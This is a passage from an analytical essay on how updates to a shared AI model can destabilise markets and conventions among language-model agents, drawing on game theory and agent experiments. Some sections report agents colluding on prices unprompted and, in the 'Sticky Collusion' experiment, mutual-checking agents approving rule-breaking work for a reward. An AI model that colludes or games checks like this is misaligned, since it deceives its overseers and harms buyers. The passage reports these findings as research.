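4q ≥ 3, or q ≥ 0.75.

The game has two stable equilibria. If all the agents cooperate, each saves $4, and an agent that switched to playing safe would save only $3. If they all play safe, each saves $3, and an agent that switched to cooperating would save nothing.

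Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their actions together so that every member gains. In Nash's notation, for every group C and every set of alternatives r_C open to that group, at least one member i has

pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; r_C).

Universal cooperation passes this test because no agent can save more than $4, while universal safe play fails because all 100 agents would gain a dollar each if they switched together. But Aumann's test covers only changes that benefit the agents who make them. Nobody chooses an update's side effects for the agents' benefit, so the test can't show that cooperation is safe from updates.

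Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern suggested a test in 2006 that covers both kinds of change. They wanted computer protocols to withstand up to k players who collude for gain and up to t faulty players who might do anything. An equilibrium passes the second part if the faulty players can't make anyone else worse off. Agents that an update has changed for no good reason resemble the faulty players. Universal safe play withstands any number of them, because playing safe always saves $3. Cooperation doesn't withstand even one, because each of the other 99 agents now has a 1 in 99 chance of meeting it and loses about 4 cents a day on average. The test is stricter than a market needs, since a loss that small wouldn't lead anyone to give up bulk orders.

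The measure closest to a tipping threshold is p-dominance, which Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin defined in 1995. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is the best choice whenever that player thinks the others will play theirs with probability at least p. A lower p means a sturdier equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the lowest p is 0.75 for cooperation and 0.25 for safe play. With 100 agents, cooperation therefore survives if 24 of them switch to playing safe, but not if 25 do.

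| | Everyone cooperates | Everyone plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | Yes | Yes |
| **Strong equilibrium** | Yes | No |
| **Withstands one faulty player** | No | Yes |
| **Lowest p** | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Because p-dominance depends on beliefs, cooperation can break even if an update changes nothing. If a provider announces a "more cautious" model and agents conclude there is a 30 percent chance that any given partner will now play safe, they should play safe too. If an unannounced update makes some agents play safe, the others keep cooperating until they have lost a few bulk orders.

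### Why three providers can be worse than one

Suppose all 100 agents cooperate, and each provider's next update has a 5 percent chance of making its agents switch to playing safe. If the providers have the same number of agents and their updates are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least 25 agents switch at once.

| Providers | Updates that must go wrong | Chance that cooperation breaks |
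|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 5% |
| **2** | 1 | 9.8% |
| **3** | 1 | 14.3% |
| **5** | 2 | 2.3% |
| **10** | 3 | 1.2% |
| **100, one per agent** | 25 | About 1 in 50 billion |

With three providers, cooperation breaks almost three times as often as with one. Each still serves more than a quarter of the agents, so a bad update from any of the three can break cooperation. Variety helps only when each provider's share is below the tipping threshold. This is a stronger version of Schneier's point about firms with two operating systems. If a few companies serve nearly all the agents in a market, adding one more large provider could make a break more likely.

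Whether cooperation survives an update depends on the share of agents that actually change. In the earlier example of a provider that served 40 percent of a market, an update changed the behavior of only 10 percent. In the stag hunt, the other agents would then still save $3.60 on average by cooperating, and bulk orders would continue. The table assumes that providers' updates are independent. If companies copy each other's training methods, several updates may go wrong in the same way, and having ten providers would protect the market less than the table suggests. The risk also accumulates with each update, so a single provider that updates four times a year has an 18.5 percent chance of breaking cooperation within the year.

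In a 1993 model by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, players move toward whichever action currently has the higher payoff, but each occasionally and independently makes a random mistake. A population leaves an equilibrium only when enough players make mistakes at the same time. In the stag hunt, about a quarter of the players must make mistakes to end cooperation, compared with about three-quarters to end safe play. If mistakes are rare, then over a very long time the population therefore spends nearly all its time playing safe.

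The average wait for enough simultaneous mistakes to end cooperation grows very quickly with the size of the population. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of a mistake in each round, a group of 20 stops cooperating about once every 390 rounds, and a group of 100 about once every 50 billion. Large groups of independent participants can therefore sustain a fragile convention almost indefinitely.

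A shared base model removes this protection. If one provider serves everyone, the chance that an update breaks cooperation is 5 percent whether there are 20 agents or 20 million. Safe play also loses its long-run advantage, because a single update can switch everyone to cooperation. If updates are equally likely to switch the population in either direction, it will spend about half its time in each equilibrium.

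### Recovery, a new equilibrium or a cycle

Suppose an update makes 30 percent of the agents play safe. The others now save only $2.80 on average by cooperating, so they start to play safe as well. If the provider withdraws the update after a day, before the others have reacted, bulk orders resume. If it waits until everyone plays safe, the 30 percent go back to cooperating when no one else does. They save about $1.20 each by cooperating and soon play safe again, so withdrawing an update may not restore cooperation in the market.

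How quickly a developer withdraws an update matters most when the other agents react quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o about five days after it began rolling out the update. People who meet a trading partner once a month would hardly have reacted by then, but purchasing agents that review their results every night might already have changed their habits.

A common change can also lift a group out of a bad convention, as Sweden's planned switch shows. In the stag hunt, this takes more agents than breaking a good convention does. When everyone is playing safe, at least 76 of the 100 agents must start cooperating at the same time to benefit from it. A provider that serves 40 percent of the agents can break cooperation by itself but can't restore it, even with a perfect update. It would need other providers to change their models at the same time, or an announcement that persuades the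 remaining owners.

Recovery is much easier if the old pattern is the only equilibrium. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, use the example of six scholars who decide whether to attend a conference. Scholar i values the trip itself at i, each other attendee adds 0.5, and attending costs 4.4. The scholar attends if

i + 0.5N − 4.4 ≥ 0,

where N is the number of other attendees. In equilibrium scholars 3, 4, 5 and 6 attend. Scholar 3 gains only 0.1, and scholar 2 would lose 0.4.

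Now suppose that agents make these decisions, and an update makes the agents of scholars 5 and 6 decline. Scholar 3 would meet only scholar 4 and lose 0.9, so she stays home. Scholar 4 would then be alone and lose 0.4, so he stays home too, and the conference is empty. If the provider withdraws the update, scholars 5 and 6 attend again, because the trip is worth it to them even alone. Scholar 4 then gains from joining them, and scholar 3 follows. The old pattern returns by itself because an empty conference is not an equilibrium without the update.

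A third possibility is a cycle, which is most likely where participants do better by choosing differently from one another. Suppose the drivers of 100 delivery vans choose between two roads, and a trip takes as many minutes as there are vans on that road. In equilibrium, 50 vans take each road and every trip takes 50 minutes. If 60 vans start on one road and the drivers reconsider one at a time, ten switch and the traffic settles into that equilibrium. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that congestion games like this always have an equilibrium, and that players who improve their choices one at a time always reach one.

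Vans that reconsider simultaneously may never settle. Suppose each van on yesterday's busier road switches with probability r. On average, the busier road then ends up with

100 / (2 − r)

vans, and the roads take turns being busier. With r = 0.1, the split is about 53 to 47, and the average trip takes 50.1 minutes. If an update makes the agents respond to every delay, so that r = 1, all 100 vans take the same road each day and every trip takes 100 minutes. Each agent follows the latest traffic figures more closely than before, which an owner testing a single van would count as an improvement. The large number of unwanted matches between copies of one model in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* suggests that agents wouldn't reliably spread out by themselves.

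These calculations assume that agents respond sensibly to payoffs, which language models often fail to do. Liu and colleagues had 50 agents based on GPT-5 play a larger version of the conference game and predict how many would take part. Theory gives a single correct answer at each price, but the agents predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, and their predictions differed widely. The predictions moved closer together when past outcomes had risen or fallen steadily, and further apart when past outcomes had been uneven. An update that disrupts participation leaves an uneven history, so language-model agents might return to the old pattern more slowly than the six scholars do.

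### Conventions that one model keeps and another abandons

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how language-model agents coordinate on naming conventions. They repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24, all running the same model. Each of the two chose a letter from a list, winning 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings, including the partner's choice and the points. Their prompts didn't mention the wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across it.

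Populations nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, they did so within 15 rounds, even with ten letters to choose from. In a simpler version, agents could choose only Q or M. An agent with no memory was about equally likely to choose either, yet all 40 populations of Meta's Llama 3 70B agents settled on M, as did all 40 populations of its successor, Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs.

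The preference for M appeared only after the agents had met a few partners. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next with a probability of 85 percent. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing to match both times, chose Q next with a probability of only 45 percent. A provider that tested single agents without memory would see them choose M and Q about equally often and have no reason to expect that every population would choose M.

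Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly the conventions held. They gave every agent a memory containing only successful matches on one letter, then introduced a few committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how large this committed group had to be, relative to the population, before everyone switched. M is the strong convention, the one populations tended to reach from scratch, and Q is the weak one.

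| | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B** | 67% | 46% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 13% | 2% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 42% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 21% | 21% |

If only payoffs mattered, the threshold would be 50 percent for both letters, because an agent that knew everyone's choice would choose the majority's letter. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 percent. The models' thresholds range from zero to 67 percent in the same game, so the threshold depends on how a model reacts to recent experience as well as on the payoffs. An update can therefore change how many departures a convention can withstand, even if the update itself causes none.

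The zero for Llama 3.1 is the most relevant result for updates because it shows that the newer model's tendencies were incompatible with the old convention. Llama 3 agents with a memory of agreement on Q kept choosing Q indefinitely. Llama 3.1 agents with the same kind of memory immediately switched to M, although no committed agent was present and every meeting they remembered had been a success. An agent that switches alone from a universal convention loses 150 points per meeting, so by Nash's test they had no reason to leave.

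If a provider replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in a market where everyone used Q, and the agents kept their memories, we would expect a similar switch to M. The switch would do little lasting harm, since M works as well as Q, but agents would lose points during the change, and any that stayed on Llama 3 would have to switch to M too. The switch would be welcome if Q were a bad convention.

That comparison is an inference, because Ashery and colleagues ran each population on one model from start to finish. The Llama 3 populations also had 48 agents instead of 24, and in the test with committed agents they remembered three meetings instead of five. No published game experiment seems to have replaced every agent's model partway through a run while keeping their memories. Such an experiment would probably be cheap to run, since it needs only a saved set of memories and two versions of a model.

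The thresholds in the table don't translate directly into the share of agents that an update must change, because committed agents never switched letters and updated agents may switch after failing to match. When a Llama 3.1 agent failed to match in its first meeting, it switched to its partner's letter 97 percent of the time. If an update changed only an agent's first choice, most updated agents would soon go back to the majority's letter. An update that reached a small share of the population would have a lasting effect only if it changed how agents respond to experience, as the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 did.

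### Models that stop contributing

Coordination games reward agents for matching each other. Social dilemmas are harder, because each participant does better by leaving the effort to others, whatever they do. In the standard public goods game, N players each receive e tokens and contribute some of them to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides it equally. A player who contributes cᵢ tokens ends up with

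(e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N.

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back α/N, which is less than 1. If the players meet only once, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, although they would all be better off if everyone contributed. Agents that contribute anyway do so because their model tends to contribute, and a new model may not have that tendency.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with models that reason step by step. In a four-player game where the pot was doubled, each model could contribute its whole endowment or keep it. The table shows how often each contributed in 100 trials.

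| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1** | 96 | 20 |
| **Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, its Thinking version** | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek: V3, R1** | 23 | 0 |
| **Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking** | 99 | 93 |

With reasoning, three of the four companies' models contributed far less often, while Claude's rate hardly changed. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. A provider could cause a similar shift without changing the model's weights by raising the amount of reasoning its service does by default.

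In ten-round games with groups of four, all-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate and earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. Mixed groups are more informative about a partial update. With two agents of each kind, 57.5 percent contributed at first, and the rate then settled below 50 percent. The o1 agents contributed more over time and the GPT-4o agents less, until there was little difference between them. An agent pinned to an older, more cooperative model may therefore still change its behavior, because it reacts to the agents around it.

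Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it didn't make. Every owner then has a reason to adopt the less cooperative model, even though a group where everyone uses it earns less than a fifth as much as a group where no one does. Individual incentives lead to a worse collective outcome in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model too. With an update, however, owners don't have to adopt the model one by one, because the provider can switch them all at once without asking.

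People often keep up contributions to a shared pot by punishing those who don't contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same option. Seven agents running on one model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.6. Before each round, every agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished.

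| | Average contribution, in tokens | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as many as Llama. They also punished far more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

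The models also differed in how contributions changed over time. Cooperation grew or stayed high in the Llama and GPT-4o groups, but declined in the o1-mini groups until nobody contributed. Agents on o3-mini with low or medium reasoning effort kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. Contributions swung up and down with o3-mini at high effort and with o1-preview, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each. If the swings are typical, changing the effort setting alone could turn a steady group into an unstable one.

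Both studies compared models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models combine reasoning with later training that may well have changed how much they cooperate, so the studies are better evidence that a change of model can shift cooperation across a whole group than that the next update will lower it. In the one-shot game, the change ends a pattern of full contribution that depended on the agents not exploiting each other, but that pattern was never an equilibrium.

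### When the equilibrium is a cartel

Sellers that keep prices high together also maintain an equilibrium, and in this case a break is good for buyers. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns $16 for one day, after which both charge the low price from then on. If a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when

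10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.6. An update that made pricing agents less patient, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5, would end the collusion without any new law or competitor. An update that made them more patient could start it.

Sharing a model makes collusion between two sellers less likely to end and more likely to start, and both effects hurt buyers. Suppose each update has a 5 percent chance of making its agents competitive. If two colluding sellers use the same model, their collusion ends with probability 5 percent. If they use models from two independent providers, either update can start a price war, so the probability is 9.8 percent. Collusion starts in a competitive market only if both sellers change. If each update has a 5 percent chance of making its agents collude, this happens with probability 5 percent under a shared model and 0.25 percent under separate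 ones.

Language-model agents can collude without being instructed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting price wars. Seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially affected the prices. An updated base model that gives such a phrase more or less weight could therefore move prices across a market even if no owner changes a prompt.

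Prices also depend on the choice of model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 paper on repeated pricing, reports that patient agents raised prices by 57 percent on GPT-5-mini and 22 percent on DeepSeek-R1. When the agents were short-sighted, prices fell further on GPT-5-mini than on DeepSeek-R1. Switching between these models would change prices by more than many cartels raise them, although the figures come from a simulated market with few sellers.

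My calculation that buyers gain from separate models assumes that sellers collude as easily on different models as on the same one. Evidence from mixed markets complicates that assumption. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, combining a larger and a smaller model did not deter collusion and could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied markets that mix different companies' models and found that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. Price leaders emerged without anyone assigning them. Replacing a follower's model might therefore do little to prices, while replacing the leader's could end the collusion or make another seller the leader.

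The closest experiment to a model swap during a game studied a different kind of collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, with a reward that favored approving the work anyway. Once a pair had begun to approve work that broke the rule, Cahyono saved the pair's history and restarted the pair from it with one change, such as replacing one of the two agents.

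Replacing one agent didn't stop the collusion for long while the reward continued. Even when the newcomer ran on a different company's model, the pair was colluding again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Pairs with the same mix of models but no history colluded within five rounds in 38 of 90 runs. When the reward stopped and the newcomer ran on the same model as its predecessor, collusion ended because the newcomer never broke the rule. The remaining agent usually continued to break it alone.

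Memory seems to have sustained the behavior. After the reward stopped, pairs that kept their histories mostly went on colluding, even when Cahyono told them that it had stopped. Erasing both agents' memories at that point ended the collusion in every case. A provider's update normally leaves an agent's memory intact, because the owner's software stores it. Collusion might therefore survive a change of model better than the pricing calculation suggests. Cahyono's experiment can't settle this, because Cahyono replaced only one agent in each pair, and each replacement started with an empty memory. According to Cahyono, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes replacing a participant during a run as unexplored.

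### A new model that nobody ends up using

In all these examples, behavior changes because agents run on a different model or react to agents that do. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) describe what they call the Poisoned Apple effect, in which a new model changes the outcome even though no agent uses it.

Two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator who wants the fairest result chooses the rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages or how many rounds they have. In the paper's main example, four models are available at first. Under the best rules, Alice gets 0.49 of the value, Bob gets 0.50, and fairness is 1.00 out of 1.

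Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990. Under these rules neither party gains by using the new model, so neither uses it. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Releasing the model earned Alice money only because she would have used it under the old rules.

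To see how common this might be, Shapira and colleagues used results from 80,100 bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games that 13 language models had played for an earlier benchmark. They calculated the equilibria for every possible set of available models, then added one model at a time, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and each regulatory goal. A new model often helped one party and hurt the other. In some settings, up to about three in ten of these cases were Poisoned Apples. After roughly half of all additions, the regulator's previous rules were no longer the best.

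When the regulator could ban one model, the share of Poisoned Apples in bargaining games with a fairness goal rose from 25 to 41 percent. The regulator now had more ways to respond to a release, and its best response was often to both ban some other model and change the rules. The share eventually fell when the regulator could ban many models.

The result is a calculation from benchmark data on models released by early 2025, and it covers only two parties, who always find an equilibrium. It also assumes that the regulator knows how every model would perform under every set of rules and changes the rules immediately. Real regulators take years to change rules, and most markets where agents trade have no regulator to adjust the rules after each release. A trading platform could react much faster, since it can change its terms whenever a new model might disrupt its market. Its customers would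 then have to adjust to the new terms even if all their agents had stayed on the old model.

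## Simulated markets run by language-model agents

Unlike a coordination game, a market has prices that respond to what the agents do. When every agent wants the same truck, it fills up and its owner charges more, which may send some agents elsewhere. But when every trader misjudges a share in the same way, the price moves in the direction of their error. Researchers have begun to simulate such markets with language models as the buyers and sellers, and two of these simulations are detailed enough to show when a market absorbs correlated behavior and when it amplifies it. Both keep every agent on the same model from the first round to the last, so the effects of an update can only be inferred by comparing runs on different models.

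### When traders share a sound estimate

Ross and colleagues measured how similar trading models are after removing the part of their behavior that any sensible trader would share. If an asset is worth F and its price is P, they write an agent's trade as

a = λ(F − P) + r.

Here λ is how many units the agent buys for each dollar by which the asset is underpriced, and r is the rest of the trade, such as a response to a recent trend or a pessimistic analyst. An agent with a λ of 1.5 buys 30 units of an asset that is worth $120 and costs $100, and it may buy a few more because the price has been rising. Those extra purchases cancel out across many agents if they are independent, but if they are correlated, the variance of their average stays above a floor no matter how many agents trade.

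The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 47 percent of the variation in these correlations when capability was measured by people's votes on the models' answers, and 58 percent when it was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning. The variance floor was about half the variance of a single model, so adding more models of this kind could remove at most about half.

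Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could account for much of the pattern. The two measures of capability also disagree in places. Among the eight models whose scores the paper lists, GPT-5.4 nano ranks third in the votes but second to last on the test. If the pattern is real, though, updating to a more capable version could make a provider's agents behave more like agents on rival models, which would reduce the protection a market gets from having several providers.

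Ross and colleagues then built a single-asset market and ran it for 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders ran on a language model and saw a noisy estimate of the value, while the rest bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders. The researchers replaced more and more of the random traders with copies of one model and ran each mix of traders five times.

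The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's value. Agreement among the agents helped here because their shared view was roughly correct. When language models made up the whole market, the remaining error depended on how strongly they responded to the gap between price and value.

| | Units bought per dollar of underpricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
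| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite** | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet was the most capable of the three models, but it left the largest pricing error because it traded the most cautiously. Moving every trader from Gemini to Sonnet would have raised the error by 58 percent, even though each owner would have switched to a better model. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows how an update that makes trading agents slightly more cautious could make market prices less accurate.

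### When they share a false one

In the next experiment, every agent also read eight market comments in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the agents still kept the price closer to the asset's value than random traders did. Every order they placed moved the price toward that value. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate.

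With the false commentary, adding language-model traders made prices less accurate instead of more accurate. The pricing error in a market of only language-model traders was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. For example, if the asset's value has just jumped to 120 while its price is still near 100, the commentary implies a value of about 92 to 96. An agent that trusts the commentary will therefore sell at 100, even though the asset is underpriced by 20. Only 68 percent of the Gemini agents' orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's moved the price in the right direction.

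The accuracy of the orders therefore fell as capability rose. This experiment only weakly supports Ross and colleagues' broader claim that better models can make a system riskier. The commentary included an instruction, and more capable models may have followed it more faithfully. Each market also contained copies of just one model, so the correlation between different models that the researchers had measured earlier could not have affected the results.

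The simulated conditions were also extreme. Real commentary is rarely unanimous for a hundred rounds, and real markets usually include someone who hasn't read it and would profit from buying an underpriced asset. The fully automated markets in the simulation had no such buyer. The researchers ran each combination only three times, which is enough to detect a fivefold increase in error but not to rank the models with confidence.

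The commentary came from outside the models, so a shared model was not the only reason the agents erred together. To separate such causes, Ross and colleagues divide the remainder r into a part that all copies of a model share, a part that all agents in the market share, and a part specific to each agent. If the variances of these parts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.2. Using several providers lowers the average correlation in the market toward 0.2, but not below it, because false news reaches agents on every model.

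An update changes the part that copies of one model share, so variety among providers should help more against a bad update than against bad news. The danger is greatest when the two coincide. For example, an update that makes a model rely more on commentary would do no visible harm until the commentary was wrong. The simulated traders also all start with the same amount of cash and the same number of shares, so they run out of one or the other at similar times. This artificial source of similarity is mostly absent from real markets.

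### Fifty shippers and one favorite carrier

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market with a limited number of trucks, unlike the previous market, where the asset never runs out. Fifty agents each have one load to ship every day for 30 days, and 20 carriers compete for the work. An agent sees each carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and names three carriers in order of preference. Its instructions are to prioritize cost, reliability, capacity or specialty, or to balance them. The platform offers the load to the agent's first choice, then to the second and third if necessary. If all three are full, the load does not ship that day and the shipper pays for the delay.

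On the first day, agents running on GPT-5.4 mini sent between 14 and 37 of their 50 first requests to a single carrier, depending on which carriers the researchers had drawn for the market. When the researchers kept one set of carriers and changed either the model, to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, or the way the platform showed reliability, the same carrier always received the most first requests, up to 38 of 50 (76 percent). It was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. Even the largest carriers could take only about four average loads a day, so most of the agents that requested this one had to use another.

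Two rules then pushed the agents apart. The first was the carriers' limited capacity. The other was a price that changed every day according to

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10(D − 1)],

where D is the number of tons that shippers asked a carrier to take, divided by the tons it could take. A carrier with twice as much demand as capacity raised its price by 10 percent, up to a fixed maximum, and a carrier with spare capacity lowered it. In one run, the favorite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first requests fell from 74 percent to about 12.

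Across five runs, the three most popular carriers together received 79 percent of first requests on the first day. By the end of the month, their share of recent first requests had fallen to 42 percent, still more than twice what random choice would produce. This shift was expensive for shippers, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and their surplus (the value of their deliveries minus what they paid) fell by half.

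To separate the effects of the two rules, the researchers made prices adjust more slowly. With a factor of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the favorite received 41 percent of first requests on the second day, compared with 23 percent at the original rate. By the thirtieth day, its share was only about 15 to 17 percent at either rate. The capacity limit therefore caused most of the spread of requests across carriers, while prices determined how fast it happened. Demand that the favorites couldn't handle also gave new carriers a chance. One excellent carrier started with a very poor rating based on four reviews, but it served 81 loads during the month and ended with a rating close to its true reliability.

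When all 50 shippers used the same fixed scoring formula and could see all 20 carriers, they found trucks for only 23 percent of loads, compared with around 90 percent for the language-model agents. If every shipper names the same three carriers, those carriers can take only about a dozen of the 50 loads. The language-model agents' choices varied much more, probably because the agents had different priorities and some randomness in their answers.

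### What changed the outcome

The number of carriers each agent could see strongly affected how concentrated the market became. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share stayed between 26 and 31 percent when agents chose from random lists of up to ten carriers, but rose to 43 percent when they saw all 20. Much of this difference arises because short lists often leave out the favorite. A random list of three includes it only 15 percent of the time, so only about seven or eight of the 50 agents could choose it.

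Telling agents how much room each carrier had left that day was the most effective remedy. Agents that placed their requests later could see that the favorite carrier was nearly full, so demand mostly didn't pile up there. The top three carriers' final share was 29 percent, compared with 46 percent across ten runs without this information, and the shippers' surplus doubled. Shuffling the list or showing which carriers were popular had no clear effect. Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect either. It lowered the share to 41 percent, but with only five runs, the difference could be due to chance. Mixing models can't spread demand very far if they all prefer the same carrier.

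The paper concludes that what a platform displays matters more than the choice of model, but its results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal when everyone uses the same one. With all 20 carriers on display, the top three ended with 51 percent of requests from Gemini agents and at most 31 percent from Claude agents. That gap is at least as large as the benefit of showing remaining capacity. The runs on different models also had different carriers, so differences between the markets may explain part of the gap. Still, an update that changed agents' choices by this much could cancel the benefit of a well-designed display.

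How much of the first day's agreement survived depended on both the market's rules and luck. In ten runs with the same rules and model, the top three carriers' final share ranged from about a third to over 60 percent. Most of this variation came from the random draw of carriers and loads. The first-day agreement is probably an upper limit, as the researchers acknowledge, because all the agents used the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priority. Real shippers also have their own contracts and software.

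Updating the model in the middle of the month might repeat the crowding of the first day. Suppose the new version made many agents prefer a carrier that few had wanted before. The carrier's price would still reflect the earlier low demand, so the agents would rush to it together until its trucks filled up and its price rose. Remembering their last five shipments would give the agents some protection, but the market would have to spread them out again, at a further cost to shippers. The simulation's code is public, so someone could test this by replacing the model on day 15 and changing nothing else.

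### Before and after traders refit

A new AI model's effects on a market can keep growing after its first day because its trades become data for everyone else. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) gives the closest formal account of how an update might affect a market this way. In its theoretical model, investors combine public records with private clues, such as seeing on a visit that a supplier is busy. Some then adopt a more capable forecasting algorithm.

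Shimao distinguishes three stages after an upgrade. In the first auction, the new algorithm trades in a market whose past prices all come from the old algorithm. Over the following auctions, nobody changes an algorithm, but the new prices enter the public record and alter every algorithm's forecasts. Finally, investors, including those who never upgraded, refit their algorithms to the changed market.

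The model measures how clearly prices reveal what investors have learned privately. In one example, this precision fell from 2.47 before the upgrade to 2.26 in the first auction and 2.07 after refitting. An observer who checked only the first auction, the most natural time to look, would therefore have missed nearly half of the decline.

Prices can reveal less even though each upgraded investor forecasts better. For each dollar of good private news, an investor in the simplest version of the model buys

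w/(γv)

units of the asset. Here w is the weight that the private clue gets in the forecast, v is the variance that remains after the clue, and γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose γ is 1, and an investor who has read the public record is still uncertain about the asset's underlying value, with a variance of 1. The clue's error also has a variance of 1, and unforeseeable events add another 1 to the variance of the payoff. The clue then gets a weight of 1/2 and the remaining variance is 1.5, so the investor buys a third of a unit per dollar of good news.

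Now suppose a better algorithm extracts more information from the public record, halving the remaining uncertainty from 1 to 0.5. The clue's weight falls to 1/3 and the remaining variance to 1.33, so the investor buys only a quarter of a unit. Greater confidence encourages larger trades, but the smaller weight on the clue has a stronger effect. The example ignores what the investor could learn from the price itself. When many investors do this, their private discoveries affect the price less.

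Shimao finds that in one case much of the further loss after refitting came from investors who had not upgraded. Like the cooperative agents in the mixed public goods groups, a trading agent that stays on the old model can therefore change its behavior, because it reads prices that updated agents have moved.

In Shimao's numerical example, as the better algorithm spreads, a well-equipped observer can learn about 13 percent less from the price, but an observer limited to simple analysis can learn about 36 percent more, because the price now reflects some of the stronger algorithm's work. For the same reason, the benefit of upgrading falls by more than half. Owners may therefore lose less by delaying the upgrade once others have made it.

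It is unclear whether such a market settles down. When Shimao trained neural networks repeatedly on the market they were trading in, several of their coefficients stabilized if every round used the same random disturbances, but kept drifting with fresh data. A provider that updates its model every few months could therefore release a new version before the market has adjusted to the last one.

Shimao also gave two commercial models from the same developer, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, identical anonymous financial data for 50 company quarters, along with an invented private estimate of each company's next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6 percent less in response to the private estimate. The shift is small but in the direction the theory predicts, and a trader using one of these models would have had no reason to notice it.

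The theory assumes that an upgrade improves forecasts, so it fits less well when an update makes a model worse or changes only how much risk it takes. It describes what information prices contain, so it can't predict a crash. The stage in which unchanged algorithms work from a changed price history applies directly to language-model agents. Their owners usually can't refit the base model, so the refitting stage is at best comparable to rewriting the agents' prompts or waiting for the provider to train the model on newer data.

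### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Traders that run on different models could still act alike if they copied one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models do this. They count a trader as herding only if it ignores its private information to follow the market.

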